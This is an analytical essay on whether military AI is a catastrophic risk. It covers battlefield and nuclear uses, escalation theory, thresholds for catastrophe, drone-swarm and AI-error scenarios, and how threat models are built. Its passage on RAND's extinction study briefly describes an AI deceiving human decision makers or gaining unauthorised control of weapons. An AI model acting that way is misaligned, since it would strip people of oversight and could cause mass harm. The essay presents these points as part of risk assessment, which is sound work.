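# Military AI and Catastrophic Risk to International Order

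## Military AI and the international order it might disturb

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software built on machine learning, including the language models behind chatbots, that armed forces use to sense, analyse, advise, plan or act. A machine-learning program derives its behaviour from patterns in data, whereas older software followed rules that programmers wrote. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre compare AI to the computer or the internal combustion engine in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. AI is a general-purpose technology, unlike the missile or the submarine. Armies can apply it to recruiting and promotion as readily as to targeting, so a judgment about military AI means little unless it specifies the use.

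Military AI might be another of the dangers that armed forces already live with, such as training accidents and friendly fire. It might instead be a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could cause harm on a global scale, such as a nuclear war. It might also be a risk factor, which makes a catastrophe more likely without causing one by itself. Assessing these possibilities requires some vocabulary for the technology and for the relations between states that it might upset.

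### What armed forces use AI for

Intelligence analysis is the least dramatic use of military AI. The US military's Maven Smart System, which the government owns and Palantir develops, combines intelligence reports, drone video, satellite imagery and maps. It has more than 100,000 users, according to a Pentagon official (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*), and officials say it handles about 6 million pages of text a day (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). No staff could read that much. People still judge what the material means, but they rely on the software to select it and may never see what it passed over.

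A decision-support system goes a step further, since it informs or recommends a course of action while a person makes the decision. Maven does this too. Its users can identify targets, weigh responses and track outcomes in a single interface, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026). Terrill reports that Defense Department officials said publicly that they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in Iran in the first 96 hours of Operation Epic Fury, an average of about one target every three minutes. The number comes from the institution that runs the system, and it does not show how long anyone spent on a given target, because many teams may have worked in parallel. Still, it gives an idea of how fast people now approve what software proposes.

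Toni Erskine and Steven Miller, two scholars of international relations, expect similar software to reach the leaders who decide whether to fight at all. In *Computer says, “war”?*, Erskine and Miller (2026) write that human decision makers would remain the "final arbiters" in such systems. Formal authority does not guarantee independent judgement, however, because people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when their own evidence should make them doubt it. Scale AI already offers Defense Llama, a version of Meta's language model Llama 3, for planning operations and studying an adversary's weak points.

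An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. People decide whether to switch it on, where to use it and against what kinds of target, but do not decide on each attack. Air defence systems worked this way long before machine learning was used for the task, because a crew may have only seconds to stop a missile. The American Patriot system, still in service, has such an automatic mode. In 2003, misplaced confidence in its ability to tell friend from foe led to friendly fire (Horowitz 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*).

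A ship's captain can interpret a broad order during an encounter at sea. CNAS gives the example "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war". Horowitz and Scharre held in 2021 that no AI system could understand such guidance, but that claim is weaker now that language models have become much better at following loosely worded instructions. Their other point holds up better. A commander who sends an autonomous system into a contested sea has fixed some of its responses beforehand, and no commander can foresee every situation it will meet.

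Cyber operations span the full range of human control. Someone who asks a language model for malicious code still chooses the victim and the moment. Software that detects an intrusion and automatically strikes back at the presumed source leaves nobody a choice at the time. Erskine and Miller include such automated responses among the ways a state could, in effect, let a machine start a conflict. Governments say little about their offensive tools, so this example is a possible case rather than a documented one. Puscas (2023), in *AI and International Security*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, worries mainly about speed and scale, because AI could let an attacker hit many satellite, navigation and surveillance systems at once.

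The last group of uses concerns nuclear weapons. Early-warning systems detect an incoming attack, and command systems carry the leader's orders to the forces that would launch. Puscas notes that nuclear-armed states do not publish how much they use AI in either, though early warning looks like the most attractive place for it. In a 2022 study, engineers used a neural network to pick out targets in radar signals more accurately. Official commitments still give humans a large role. The United States pledged in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a "human in the loop" for every action critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, and in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should control them.

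To show why this matters, Horowitz recalls a false alarm in 1983, when a Soviet warning system that used no machine learning reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, correctly reported a malfunction. A pledge to keep a person in that role does not guarantee that the person will question the system's warning.

### Order, stability and escalation

International order means the distribution of power, the rules and the expectations that keep relations between states predictable and major war rare. One such rule is the United Nations Charter's ban on using force, which has explicit exceptions. A great power is a state that can fight a major war far from home and shape world politics, as the United States did when it led a United Nations force in Korea in 1950. Today the great powers are mainly the United States, China and Russia.

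Strategic stability is a condition in which no nuclear-armed state feels pressure to strike first, even in a crisis. War is still possible, but Horowitz explains that in a stable relationship it should come only if somebody deliberately chooses it. Two rivals that keep all their nuclear bombers on open runways lack this stability, because whichever attacks first can destroy the other's bombers on the ground. States usually address this problem with a second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate. A missile submarine on patrol provides this capability because it survives even if the enemy destroys every base at home.

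Wars also escalate, and in different ways. The fullest account is *Dangerous Thresholds* (Morgan, Mueller and colleagues, 2008), a RAND study for the US Air Force. It defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. Much of the danger arises because thresholds are a matter of perception, so one side can cross a threshold without realizing that the other sees one. In Bosnia in 1995, for example, NATO planners chose cruise missiles to hit one target for purely practical reasons, but Serbian leaders saw the new weapon as a major escalation.

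A state escalates deliberately when it knowingly crosses such a line and expects to gain from it. Germany did this in the First World War when it began unrestricted submarine warfare, hoping to cripple the British economy.

Inadvertent escalation happens when one side deliberately takes an action without realizing that it crosses a line that matters to the other. In late 1950 United Nations forces drove north through Korea, and China entered the war after Washington failed to grasp its warnings. Later work with Chinese records suggests that the crossing of the 38th parallel provoked Beijing, though historians thought for decades that it was the approach to the Yalu River, much further north on the Chinese border.

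Accidental escalation follows from an act that nobody with authority intended. On 24 August 1940, for example, German bombers hit London by mistake. Britain raided Berlin the next night, and the exchange contributed to Germany's decision to begin the Blitz.

Morgan and colleagues separate these mechanisms because each calls for a different remedy. Threats can deter a deliberate step but not an inadvertent one, because the government taking it does not know it is crossing the other side's line and must first learn where that line is. Preventing accidents requires reliable equipment, trained operators and clear orders. These remedies can also conflict. Keeping forces on hair-trigger alert may deter a deliberate attack but make an accident more likely, and any proposal for safer military AI faces the same trade-off.

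### Three questions that people confuse

Much of the public argument about military AI concerns legal and humanitarian questions, such as whether an autonomous weapon can tell a soldier from a civilian and who is responsible for a wrongful strike. Erskine and Miller describe a "prevailing preoccupation" with such weapons and with the systems Israel used to recommend targets in Gaza. They think both deserve study, but want more attention given to the earlier decision to go to war.

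The second question, which defence ministries tend to care about more, is whether AI helps their side win. The third, and the subject here, is whether it makes large-scale catastrophe more likely. This question is closest to the strategic analysis in *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (Black, 2026), which covers the balance between attack and defence, the spread of weapons and the danger of war between states.

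The answers can differ sharply for the same system. Morgan and colleagues recount an example from the 1980s that didn't involve AI, in which the political scientist Barry Posen warned that NATO, in a conventional war in Europe, might attack Soviet air-defence radars and missile submarines as part of its ordinary operations. These are military targets, and sinking the submarines would have been a naval success. Yet Soviet leaders might have concluded that they were about to lose their means of retaliation and used nuclear weapons while they still could. The attacks would have been lawful and militarily advantageous, but they would also have increased the danger of nuclear war.

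Conversely, a targeting program that mistakes civilians for fighters in a local war may produce a grave crime without giving any great power a reason to attack another. This does not excuse the program, but it does mean that the severity of a wrong is poor evidence of how much strategic danger it creates.

CNAS raises the possibility that leaders will accept more risk if they believe that machines spare their soldiers' lives or make strikes more precise. Weapons that are individually more humane could then lead to more frequent use of force. Leaders might instead come to regard AI systems as uniquely dangerous and hold back. The claim that more humane weapons make the world safer therefore needs its own argument, because it does not follow from the precision of a single strike.

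### The debate in outline

Those who fear the worst think military AI could lead to war between great powers in several new ways. A warning system trained on simulated attacks, because there are hardly any real ones to learn from, could raise a false alarm, and an operator who trusts it too much could pass the alarm on. Better sensors and faster analysis could help one state find another's missile submarines and mobile launchers, which could tempt the owner to use them early. Combat could also become too fast for people to control, which Chinese writers call a battlefield "singularity" and some Americans call "hyperwar". CNAS takes the idea seriously because a military that would prefer to keep people in charge may remove them anyway if it expects its rival to do so. A small mistake could then become a catastrophe before anyone had time to intervene. None of this requires the software to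 malfunction, and Horowitz and Scharre stress that even robust, secure systems that work properly could unsettle relations between states.

Sceptics reply that these routes assume remarkably reckless armed forces, willing, for example, to fully automate their early warning. Horowitz, who worked on emerging capabilities at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, explains their case that militaries test their systems and want them to work, and that leaders dislike anything that limits their options in a nuclear crisis. He also presents the case for alarm and does not say which is stronger. He argues that the use of AI in nuclear systems is at so early a stage that it is hard to make even a weak empirical claim about its effect on stability. *Strategic competition in the age of AI*, a broader study for RAND by Black, Eken and colleagues (2024), likewise lists "deep uncertainty" among its most important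 findings. Horowitz does predict, from theory, that states that trust their second-strike forces should have little reason to take dangerous gambles with AI, while those that fear for their arsenals, perhaps North Korea or even Pakistan, may find automation more tempting. If he is right, the sceptics' confidence in military caution is least justified for states with small, vulnerable arsenals.

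## What would make military AI a catastrophic risk

No agreed threshold separates a catastrophe from an ordinary disaster, and some of the disagreement about military AI comes from people using different thresholds. In *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023) count an event as a catastrophe only if it kills at least one million people, over anything from minutes to several years, across several regions of the world. They needed a number because an attack with new weapons might fall on either side of the threshold, killing 300,000 people or three million.

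The death toll Maas and colleagues chose as their threshold falls between two figures in an early definition by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković. They thought 10,000 deaths might be too few and 10 million enough, even if some region of the world escaped unharmed. Maas and colleagues count only deaths, but Bostrom and Ćirković also accepted 10 trillion dollars of economic loss instead, so a cyberattack that wrecked the world's banks could meet their definition while killing hardly anyone.

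Other definitions concern civilisation's capacity to function. RAND's *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024) describes threats that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization". According to New Space Economy, the US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 uses a similar standard and treats extinction separately, as existential risk. CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024) instead defines a catastrophe by its effect on governments, as an event that requires the highest level of state response and that the state at first cannot manage. It defines an existential disaster as one that overwhelms every state and ends in extinction or irreversible collapse.

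Whether a familiar event counts as catastrophic depends on the threshold. The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed at least 214,000 people, well short of a million, yet any government would struggle to cope with such an attack today. The Second World War killed about 75 million people across several continents, so it passes the million-death threshold. It came nowhere near causing human extinction, and historians could disagree about whether it set civilisation back. The death count is the most practical of these standards for judging weapons because anyone can check a scenario against it.

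### Direct risks and risk factors

An asteroid is a direct risk because the impact itself does the damage, whereas a risk factor does harm by increasing other risks. The philosopher Toby Ord introduced the idea of an existential risk factor in *The Precipice* (2020), borrowing from public health. Researchers in that field count deaths from cancer and heart attacks, but they also estimate how much illness would disappear if nobody smoked. The amount is very large, although smoking is not itself a disease.

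Ord asked the same question about war between great powers. The contribution of such war to existential risk is the chance of an existential catastrophe this century as things stand, minus the chance if great-power war were impossible. Ord put the first figure at about one in six and thought that removing great-power war might cut it by as much as a tenth of that, or about 1.7 percentage points. These numbers are his personal judgement, but the same calculation is useful with other estimates.

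It also differs from asking how likely a war is to destroy humanity by itself. 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* puts the chance of an existential catastrophe directly due to war in the next century between 0.05% and 2%. Ord's contribution covers more, because hostile powers may also rush dangerous technologies or fail to cooperate against a pandemic.

Whether something is a direct risk or a risk factor depends partly on the threshold for catastrophe. Ord treats great-power war largely as a risk factor, because humanity could lose tens of millions of people and still recover. With a threshold of one million deaths, the same war is itself the catastrophe, and military AI may be a risk factor for it. Adding the danger from military AI to the danger from nuclear war would therefore count many of the same deaths twice.

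The size of a risk factor also depends on circumstances. For example, anything that helps a war escalate adds more risk when war is more likely. In *The Precipice*, Ord called it "almost unthinkable" that great powers would fight each other during the 2020s, but he later wrote that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had brought the danger substantially closer.

*Converging Risks* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, treats risk as threat multiplied by vulnerability multiplied by consequence. AI may increase all three by strengthening attackers, adding opaque systems that can fail, and leaving less time to contain the damage. Because the terms multiply, a 20% rise in each would raise the total risk by about 73%. Better defences could lower the same three terms, so the formula alone can't be used to determine whether AI makes the world more dangerous overall.

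### A mass attack by autonomous drones

A mass attack by small autonomous drones is the strongest candidate for a direct risk, since the drones themselves would do the killing. The physicist Anthony Aguirre estimates that inflicting 100,000 casualties would cost $40 million. He assumes that each drone costs $100 and half of them succeed, so the attack would take 200,000 drones costing $20 million, which he doubles to cover delivery. On the same assumptions, a million casualties would require two million drones and $400 million, which a great power could easily afford.

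Maas and colleagues nevertheless think that swarms are unlikely to reach their threshold in the near future, partly because states have better options for killing on this scale. By the estimates they cite, an American B61 nuclear bomb costs $4.9 million and a Minuteman III missile with three warheads costs $48.5 million. Since a single nuclear weapon can kill hundreds of thousands of people, drones look somewhat less cost-effective. That gives nuclear-armed states little reason to switch, but the argument is weaker for those without nuclear weapons. Drones may be easier for them to obtain, as Maas and colleagues acknowledge, because drones do not require closely controlled materials such as uranium or plutonium.

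Maas and colleagues also doubted that anyone could get enough drones for a catastrophic attack. In 2019 the defence information company Janes expected the world to buy about 80,000 surveillance drones and 2,000 attack drones over the next decade. But consumers bought around five million drones in 2020 alone, so Maas and colleagues accepted that such an attack might become possible if civilian factories all switched to making weapons.

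Maas and colleagues' argument can no longer rely much on limited manufacturing capacity. Ukraine's defence ministry announced in 2025 that it planned to buy about 4.5 million first-person-view drones that year. These are small aircraft that a pilot steers through a video link, usually to carry explosives into a target. Janes was presumably thinking of larger and more expensive machines, but a single country at war was planning to buy more than twice as many drones in a year as Aguirre calculated would be needed to cause a million casualties. Maas and colleagues had allowed for this possibility, writing that a state expecting to fight an equal might raise production quickly.

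The war in Ukraine also suggests that Aguirre's success rate may be too high. If half of 4.5 million drones each caused one casualty, Ukraine would inflict more than two million casualties in a year, far more than its government has claimed. Soldiers take cover, jam radio links and hang nets over roads. Civilians in an unprepared city would be easier targets, so the success rate for the attack Aguirre considers is hard to estimate.

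Range is a more durable obstacle. Maas and colleagues expect the tiniest drones to do little beyond reconnaissance, because a small body limits the battery, processor and explosive it can carry. A drone that can kill at a useful distance has to be larger, which makes it more expensive. A very cheap drone needs a truck, ship or aircraft to bring it close to its victims, and moving two million of them into several regions would be a vast military operation. Giving each drone a deadlier weapon would reduce the number needed, but the supply of that weapon would then limit how many drones could be armed.

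On defences, Maas and colleagues rely mostly on the researcher Alexey Turchin. He thinks drone swarms could become a catastrophic risk only if drones become extremely cheap (he suggests less than $1 each), defences lag behind, militaries embrace swarms as a strategic offensive weapon, and much more advanced AI arrives late. Defences may not keep up. Jamming a pilot's radio link does little against a drone that steers itself, which is one reason armies want autonomy.

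Terrorists would face the same problems with far less money and would have to prepare in secret. They might instead attack something whose failure would spread the harm, such as a nuclear power plant. Maas and colleagues doubt that such an attack would kill a million people, and note that it does not seem to require autonomous weapons.

None of this rules out a massacre. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn believes that swarms could match the death and destruction at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, though not that of most larger nuclear weapons. Maas and colleagues also think two cases need more research: drones that spread chemical or biological agents, and governments that use drones for mass repression or genocide. The objections about range and defences are much weaker for genocide, because the victims already live within reach and have no army to protect them.

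### An AI error that starts a nuclear war

Nuclear weapons already have the destructive power to cause a catastrophe, so AI would only have to change a decision about their use, or the information behind one. Maas and colleagues therefore see much higher catastrophic potential at the intersection of AI and nuclear weapons.

There is little doubt that a large nuclear war would be catastrophic. American planners in 1955 expected their nuclear attack to kill 60 million people in the Soviet Union. The 1962 plan, which used the entire arsenal, would have killed an estimated 285 million in the targeted countries, and Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear planning at the time, recalled projections of up to 600 million deaths worldwide. Those figures leave out the effects on the climate. Some researchers think smoke from about 100 bombs on cities could cut American and Chinese maize and wheat harvests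 by 20 to 40% for five years and put as many as two billion people at risk of starvation.

Scientists disagree about that last step. The Arms Control Association's *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* explains that much depends on how much soot from burning cities would rise above the weather, where rain could not wash it out. But a handful of weapons exploding over large cities in several regions would pass the million-death threshold without any change in the climate.

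The difficult part is how AI would bring such a war about. Maas and colleagues describe six routes:

- Governments could give software authority over launches or the choice of targets.
- Faster operations could leave leaders less time to decide.
- Faults could spread from supporting systems such as electrical grids.
- False information could mislead the people in charge.
- AI-assisted hackers could attack the command systems themselves.
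- Wider military uses of AI could unsettle the nuclear balance.

Some of these routes allow a third party to provoke a nuclear war between two others, for example by tampering with one side's warning systems. Maas and colleagues call this catalytic escalation.

They do not estimate how likely any of this is. They also report that few states seem seriously interested in automating nuclear command, and that a shortage of reliable training images, such as pictures of mobile missile launchers, may limit what AI can do in nuclear targeting. So "higher potential" means that the harm would be enormous if a route were completed, not that one probably will be.

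An AI error of this kind is a risk factor in Ord's sense, since it would do little harm without the warheads. Such errors can also happen without military AI, as the Soviet false alarm of 1983 shows. The important question is therefore how much AI adds to the danger. It could even reduce the danger if better software dismissed false alarms that an older system would have passed on.

### Why ruling out extinction does not rule out catastrophe

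RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction" with nuclear weapons, in a passage quoted by The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*. The report considered three ways AI might lead to nuclear use: a government could deliberately put AI into the chain of decisions, AI could deceive the people who decide, or AI could gain unauthorised control.

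In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, the study's lead author, argues that even if AI could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, people are too numerous and too widely spread for the explosions to reach everyone. The warheads could not irradiate all usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs. Some people would probably survive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species.

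By that standard, a war that killed seven billion people would not count. Vermeer writes that a "simple global catastrophe or societal collapse was not enough for us", and he calls a nuclear war started by AI "cataclysmic". His team also asked whether an AI could deliberately exterminate humanity. It would need that objective, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people, and a way to keep running after its human maintainers had died. A faulty warning system could set off a war without any of these, so we can learn very little from the study about the chance of an accidental nuclear war.

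Some critics consider even the narrow conclusion too confident. FAS's *Nuclear War, Nuclear Winter, and Human Extinction* predicts that famine after a large nuclear war would kill most humans in a mass extinction like the one that ended the dinosaurs. That contradicts Vermeer's comparison with the meteor, although killing most humans would still leave survivors. In another passage that The Sociable quotes, RAND's researchers themselves warn that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

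Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that an AI that had already taken control could take its time dealing with survivors. This is a serious point about extinction, but it assumes that humanity has completely lost control of AI. The military danger discussed here can arise while people are still formally in charge.

### A slow loss of the rules that restrain war

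The Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organisation that promotes international cooperation against global threats, includes military AI among the risks in its report *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*. Garcia (2026), a political scientist, wrote the chapter on AI in military decision-making. Like Maas and colleagues, she considers AI in nuclear command the gravest danger. But she also fears that AI could gradually make wars easier to start, weaken the legal limits on fighting them, and eventually undermine the institutions that have helped prevent great-power war for eight decades.

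States keep their military AI secret, so rivals cannot judge what it can do and tend to assume the worst. This gives each state a reason to deploy systems before testing them properly. When something goes wrong, the commander can blame the software and the developer can blame the commander, and rules gradually weaken when nobody is held responsible for breaking them.

The decline of international rules could not be a direct risk under the definition that Maas and colleagues use. Weaker rules do not kill people by themselves, and the decline might take decades, while the definition covers connected events lasting no more than several years. The decline could still be an important risk factor, because the rules affect how many crises occur and how they end.

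AI's effect on the erosion of restraint is much harder to isolate, though. Machine learning played no part when Presidents Bush and Trump abandoned the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty respectively, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine did not depend on it either. Anyone who blames AI has to show what it adds to a decline that already has other causes. There has also been some movement toward restraint. In November 2024, 165 states voted for a United Nations resolution on AI in the military domain and only two voted against, although Garcia notes that the principles states have agreed elsewhere carry no penalties.

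Garcia describes ways that harm could occur but does not set a minimum death toll or estimate a probability, so her listing alone does not establish how large the danger is. She also counts violations of the laws of war and gaps in accountability among the dangers, which can be grave without threatening the world. Her listing is therefore compatible with RAND's finding, and a government could accept that military AI will not cause human extinction and still treat it as a global danger.

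### What the label requires

A claim that military AI is a catastrophic risk needs a stated level of harm. One million deaths across several regions within a few years is a reasonable minimum. Anyone who prefers a lower threshold can defend it, but should not then treat the risk as being as alarming as human extinction.

A risk can be catastrophic even if its probability is low. RAND (2024) included asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes in its assessment for the US government, though neither is likely in any given decade. But mere possibility is too weak a standard, because almost any technology would meet it. Military AI should count as a catastrophic risk only if there is a route to catastrophic harm with every step within reach of systems that armed forces have or are trying to acquire, and the chance of completing all the steps is large enough to matter given the number of lives at stake.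 Estimating that chance is a task for threat models.

The argument that military AI is a catastrophic risk most often goes wrong in judging how much AI contributes to the harm. For a direct risk, the AI-enabled weapon must itself be able to cause harm above the threshold. For a risk factor, the right comparison is with a world in which the same states have the same rivalries and nuclear weapons but rely on older software. As an illustration, if the chance of a nuclear war over ten years were 1% in that world and 1.2% with military AI, and the war would kill 100 million people, AI would account for 0.2 percentage points, or 200,000 deaths on average. That would make AI a serious risk factor, although five-sixths of the danger would remain if every army gave it up.

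## How threat models of great-power AI use are built

Analysts build threat models to estimate how much danger military AI adds. A threat model spells out who does what, through which steps, to cause a given harm, and what each step assumes. People can then check each claim separately. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) calls for this because evidence for one step does not automatically support the others. The paper is about human extinction, but the same rule applies to a war that most people would survive.

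### Building the chain

Chinese vessels have been putting pressure on Philippine ones at Second Thomas Shoal in the South China Sea. In a hypothetical incident there, an uncrewed Chinese patrol boat mistakes a Philippine supply ship for an attacker and sinks it. Because the United States has a mutual defence treaty with the Philippines, *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) describes these waters as the most acute current case of a local conflict that could draw in a great power.

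The analyst starts by defining the harm precisely enough that people could later tell whether it had happened. A war between the United States and China that kills at least a million people meets this test, while "instability" is too vague. RAND's researchers also worked backwards from the outcome in their extinction study, according to The Sociable.

The threat model next specifies the actors and their aims. China wants control of the shoal, the Philippines wants to keep its foothold there, and the United States wants its allies to believe its promises. None of them wants a large war, so the danger is accidental escalation. If China were looking for a pretext, the boat's mistake would matter much less, because China could probably find another one.

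A threat model should describe the AI capability and estimate when it will be available. In a scenario where a patrol boat fires on a ship, for example, the boat must have software that identifies ships and permission to fire without an officer's approval. Engineers can estimate when the software will be ready, but only a government can grant the permission, so each needs its own evidence.

Threat models differ widely in how capable they assume AI to be. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) assume only current systems, which they fear could flood leaders with information and speed up escalation in a crisis. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people across a broad range of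 tasks. A defence ministry could act on the first danger this year, but the second depends on how AI develops.

Dates also matter because opponents adapt. A 2026 RAND report, summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, predicts that AI will help armies find enemy forces by combining data from many sensors. It also predicts that armies will use AI for deception, which could keep finders from gaining a clear advantage over hiders. An analyst who assumes 2035 sensors for one side and 2026 camouflage for the other will describe a threat that is unlikely to arise.

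With those assumptions written down, the analyst can draw the causal chain. For the shoal it might run like this:

1. The boat sinks the supply ship.
2. The Philippines invokes the treaty and the United States sends warships.
3. A commander on one side fires because he expects an attack.
4. Each side strikes the other's ships and bases.
5. The war grows, perhaps to the use of nuclear weapons, and kills a million people.

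Trials of the boat's sensors would tell us something about the first step and nothing about what an American president would do.

The analyst should list each safeguard beside the step it protects. A rule that an officer must approve every shot protects the first step. After the sinking, China can admit the malfunction and pay compensation, the president can decide that the treaty does not call for warships, and commanders can telephone each other. The analyst should also check whether one failure could remove several of these safeguards at once. For example, a cyberattack on Chinese military communications might cut the officer off from both the boat and the Americans. Even a safeguard that works perfectly blocks only its own pathway, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, and another pathway may lead to the same outcome.

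Finally, the analyst goes through the same chain without AI. A nervous captain could sink the same ship, so the analyst asks whether software would make the mistake more often and whether the mistake would be harder to contain. Software can fire faster than a crew, and nobody would be on board to explain what happened. But Beijing could more credibly blame a malfunction, and Philippine return fire would kill no Chinese sailors, so the uncrewed boat might even be safer.

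### Lists of pathways

The quickest way to begin is to list every route by which AI might lead to war. In RAND's *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't* (2025), Zachary Burdette and three colleagues describe four routes to a war that somebody chooses:

- A military or economic advantage from AI could convince leaders that they have new opportunities for aggression.
- Fear that a rival is about to gain such an advantage could prompt a preventive attack.
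- Aggression could look cheaper if AI reduces the cost of war in lives and equipment.
- Economic and social upheaval could tempt leaders to direct public anger abroad.

Two more routes involve mistakes:

- AI could take military action that nobody intended, through an accident or a loss of control.
- Decision-support tools could give leaders wrong or very hawkish advice.

Burdette and his colleagues think none of the six is likely to trigger a major war directly. Leaders usually try to manage crises, nuclear deterrence discourages aggression, and institutions and human oversight limit the damage from errors. Their claim does not rule out AI as a risk factor in a war with other main causes.

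These restraints work better on some routes than others. Nuclear deterrence works strongly against the temptation to exploit a military advantage, the prospect of a war with fewer losses, and the search for a foreign enemy, because better drones would not protect a leader's cities from nuclear retaliation. It works less well against the fear behind a preventive attack if the rival is expected to gain a way to destroy nuclear forces. It offers little protection against accidents, because nobody chooses them. Preventing accidents and bad advice depends mostly on human oversight, which automation bias makes less reliable.

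A list can reveal a danger that everyone had overlooked. The British government commissioned Black and colleagues in 2024 to make a first survey of this kind, since most earlier research had concentrated on tactics or on non-military uses. But a list contains no probabilities, and its length depends on how finely the writer divides the subject. Pruet, Makanju, Reiber and colleagues (2026), in a paper for OpenAI, use only three categories: deterrence and force, the resources behind national power, and a state's ability to understand its surroundings. RAND's six pathways and the six nuclear routes that Maas and colleagues describe do not add up to twelve separate dangers, because many of them overlap.

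Researchers also tend to list the kinds of effects they set out to find. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* mentions scores of academic and think-tank projects on AI's tendency toward nuclear war, backed by millions of dollars in grants. Researchers funded to find ways AI could prevent a war could probably list many too, such as better warning systems and better treaty monitoring.

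### Scenarios and wargames

A scenario turns one pathway into a story with particular people, places and dates. Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* describes one called the "60 Second War", in which tension between the United States and China over Taiwan and AGI sets off a race to build bioweapons, drone swarms and new nuclear arms. China then invades Taiwan, which leads to a war worse than a nuclear one. Martin scores each of his scenarios from 1 to 10 for likelihood and for the chance of an existential catastrophe. He ranks war as the biggest threat, with high severity and moderate plausibility.

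Martin says that the scores come from intuition and are meant only to set research priorities. He also draws on a 2019 survey of AI researchers, in which the median respondent rated their confidence in their own estimates at 2 out of 7.

A story has to explain how one event leads to the next, so gaps are easier to notice than in a list. But adding details makes a story more convincing and less probable. If a story depends on five events, and each has an 80% chance once the previous one has happened, the whole story has a 33% chance of happening.

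Comparing several scenarios avoids some of this. A RAND report described in RAND's *Policy Currents* (2025) sets out eight possible futures with AGI. In one, "Cold War 2", many developers build AGI and America's rivals, especially China, grow stronger. A planner can look for policies that do tolerably well in all eight futures without knowing which is coming. Scenarios can also help rank risks by likelihood. Burdette and Demelash used three to conclude that a preventive war over AGI is unlikely, but that a state would be more likely to start one to keep its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining a monopoly.

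In a wargame, players make the decisions that a scenario writer would otherwise make. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* distinguishes analytic games from those meant for teaching or exploration. Designers of an analytic game test a specific hypothesis by controlling the variables and running the game many times. In the South China Sea example, they could give the same crisis to 40 teams and tell half of them that the Chinese boat had a crew. If those teams sent warships more often than the others, that would be evidence about one step in the chain.

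Wargame designers start every game in a crisis, which is rare in life, and the players know that nobody will die, so the results are not evidence of how often wars occur. Games in which language models play the leaders have a further problem, because the models may not behave as real leaders would.

Much of the literature falls short of even the analytic standard. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* objects that claims about AI's destabilising effects rest on literature reviews, alternative scenarios and illustrative wargames designed more to gain perspective than to evaluate strategy.

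### Smaller wars as a route to a great-power war

Some analysts go further and multiply the probabilities of each step in a chain. Kempkey and colleagues do this, at least in outline, to find out whether smaller wars matter more than most researchers assume. They include any war in which great powers don't fight each other directly, such as civil wars, proxy wars and Russia's war against Ukraine. They ask whether these wars could come within a factor of ten of great-power war as a source of catastrophic risk once AI is more capable.

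Their Model A follows a single war as it grows:

Risk of great-power war = rate of smaller wars × great-power involvement × escalation × (1 − de-escalation)

Involvement is the chance that great powers support opposite sides with weapons, advisers or troops. Escalation is the chance that this support pushes them toward fighting each other. De-escalation is the chance that governments then defuse the crisis, so one minus that number is the chance that they fail.

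Model B covers wars that damage relations between great powers without growing into a great-power war themselves:

Risk of great-power war = instability effect × rate of great-power crises × chance that a crisis becomes a war

The instability effect is a multiplier, and a value of 1 means that smaller wars make no difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that great powers have a crisis every two years and 1% of crises lead to war, which is a risk of 0.5% a year. A multiplier of 1.2 raises the risk to 0.6%, of which smaller wars account for 0.1 percentage points. Model B gives the total, so the analyst has to subtract the baseline to find the contribution of smaller wars.

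Kempkey and colleagues describe three pathways in these models. The most direct is a proxy war in which patrons' forces encounter each other or an ally draws its protector into the fighting. They point to Sudan, where at least six outside states support the two sides. AI might make this worse if an autonomous weapon hit a great power's forces by mistake, or if fake videos made it harder for governments to trust each other's messages.

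They judge it "somewhat likely" that this pathway raises the chance of great-power war, but admit that the increase may be small. Proxies can also keep great powers apart. Russia used proxies in the Donbas region of Ukraine from 2014 to 2022, and its confrontation with NATO became much more serious when it invaded openly.

The next pathway is a general decline in trust. In the Sahel, three military governments expelled French forces and turned to Russian paramilitaries. Armenia moved toward the West after Russia, preoccupied with Ukraine, failed to protect it from Azerbaijan in 2023. Rivals may want to test a new patron's promises, and AI could help them by making disinformation cheaper to produce and surveillance more effective. Kempkey and colleagues consider a destabilising effect somewhat likely in the near term and likely later. The size of the effect depends on whether tools for verifying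 images and recordings keep up with tools for faking them.

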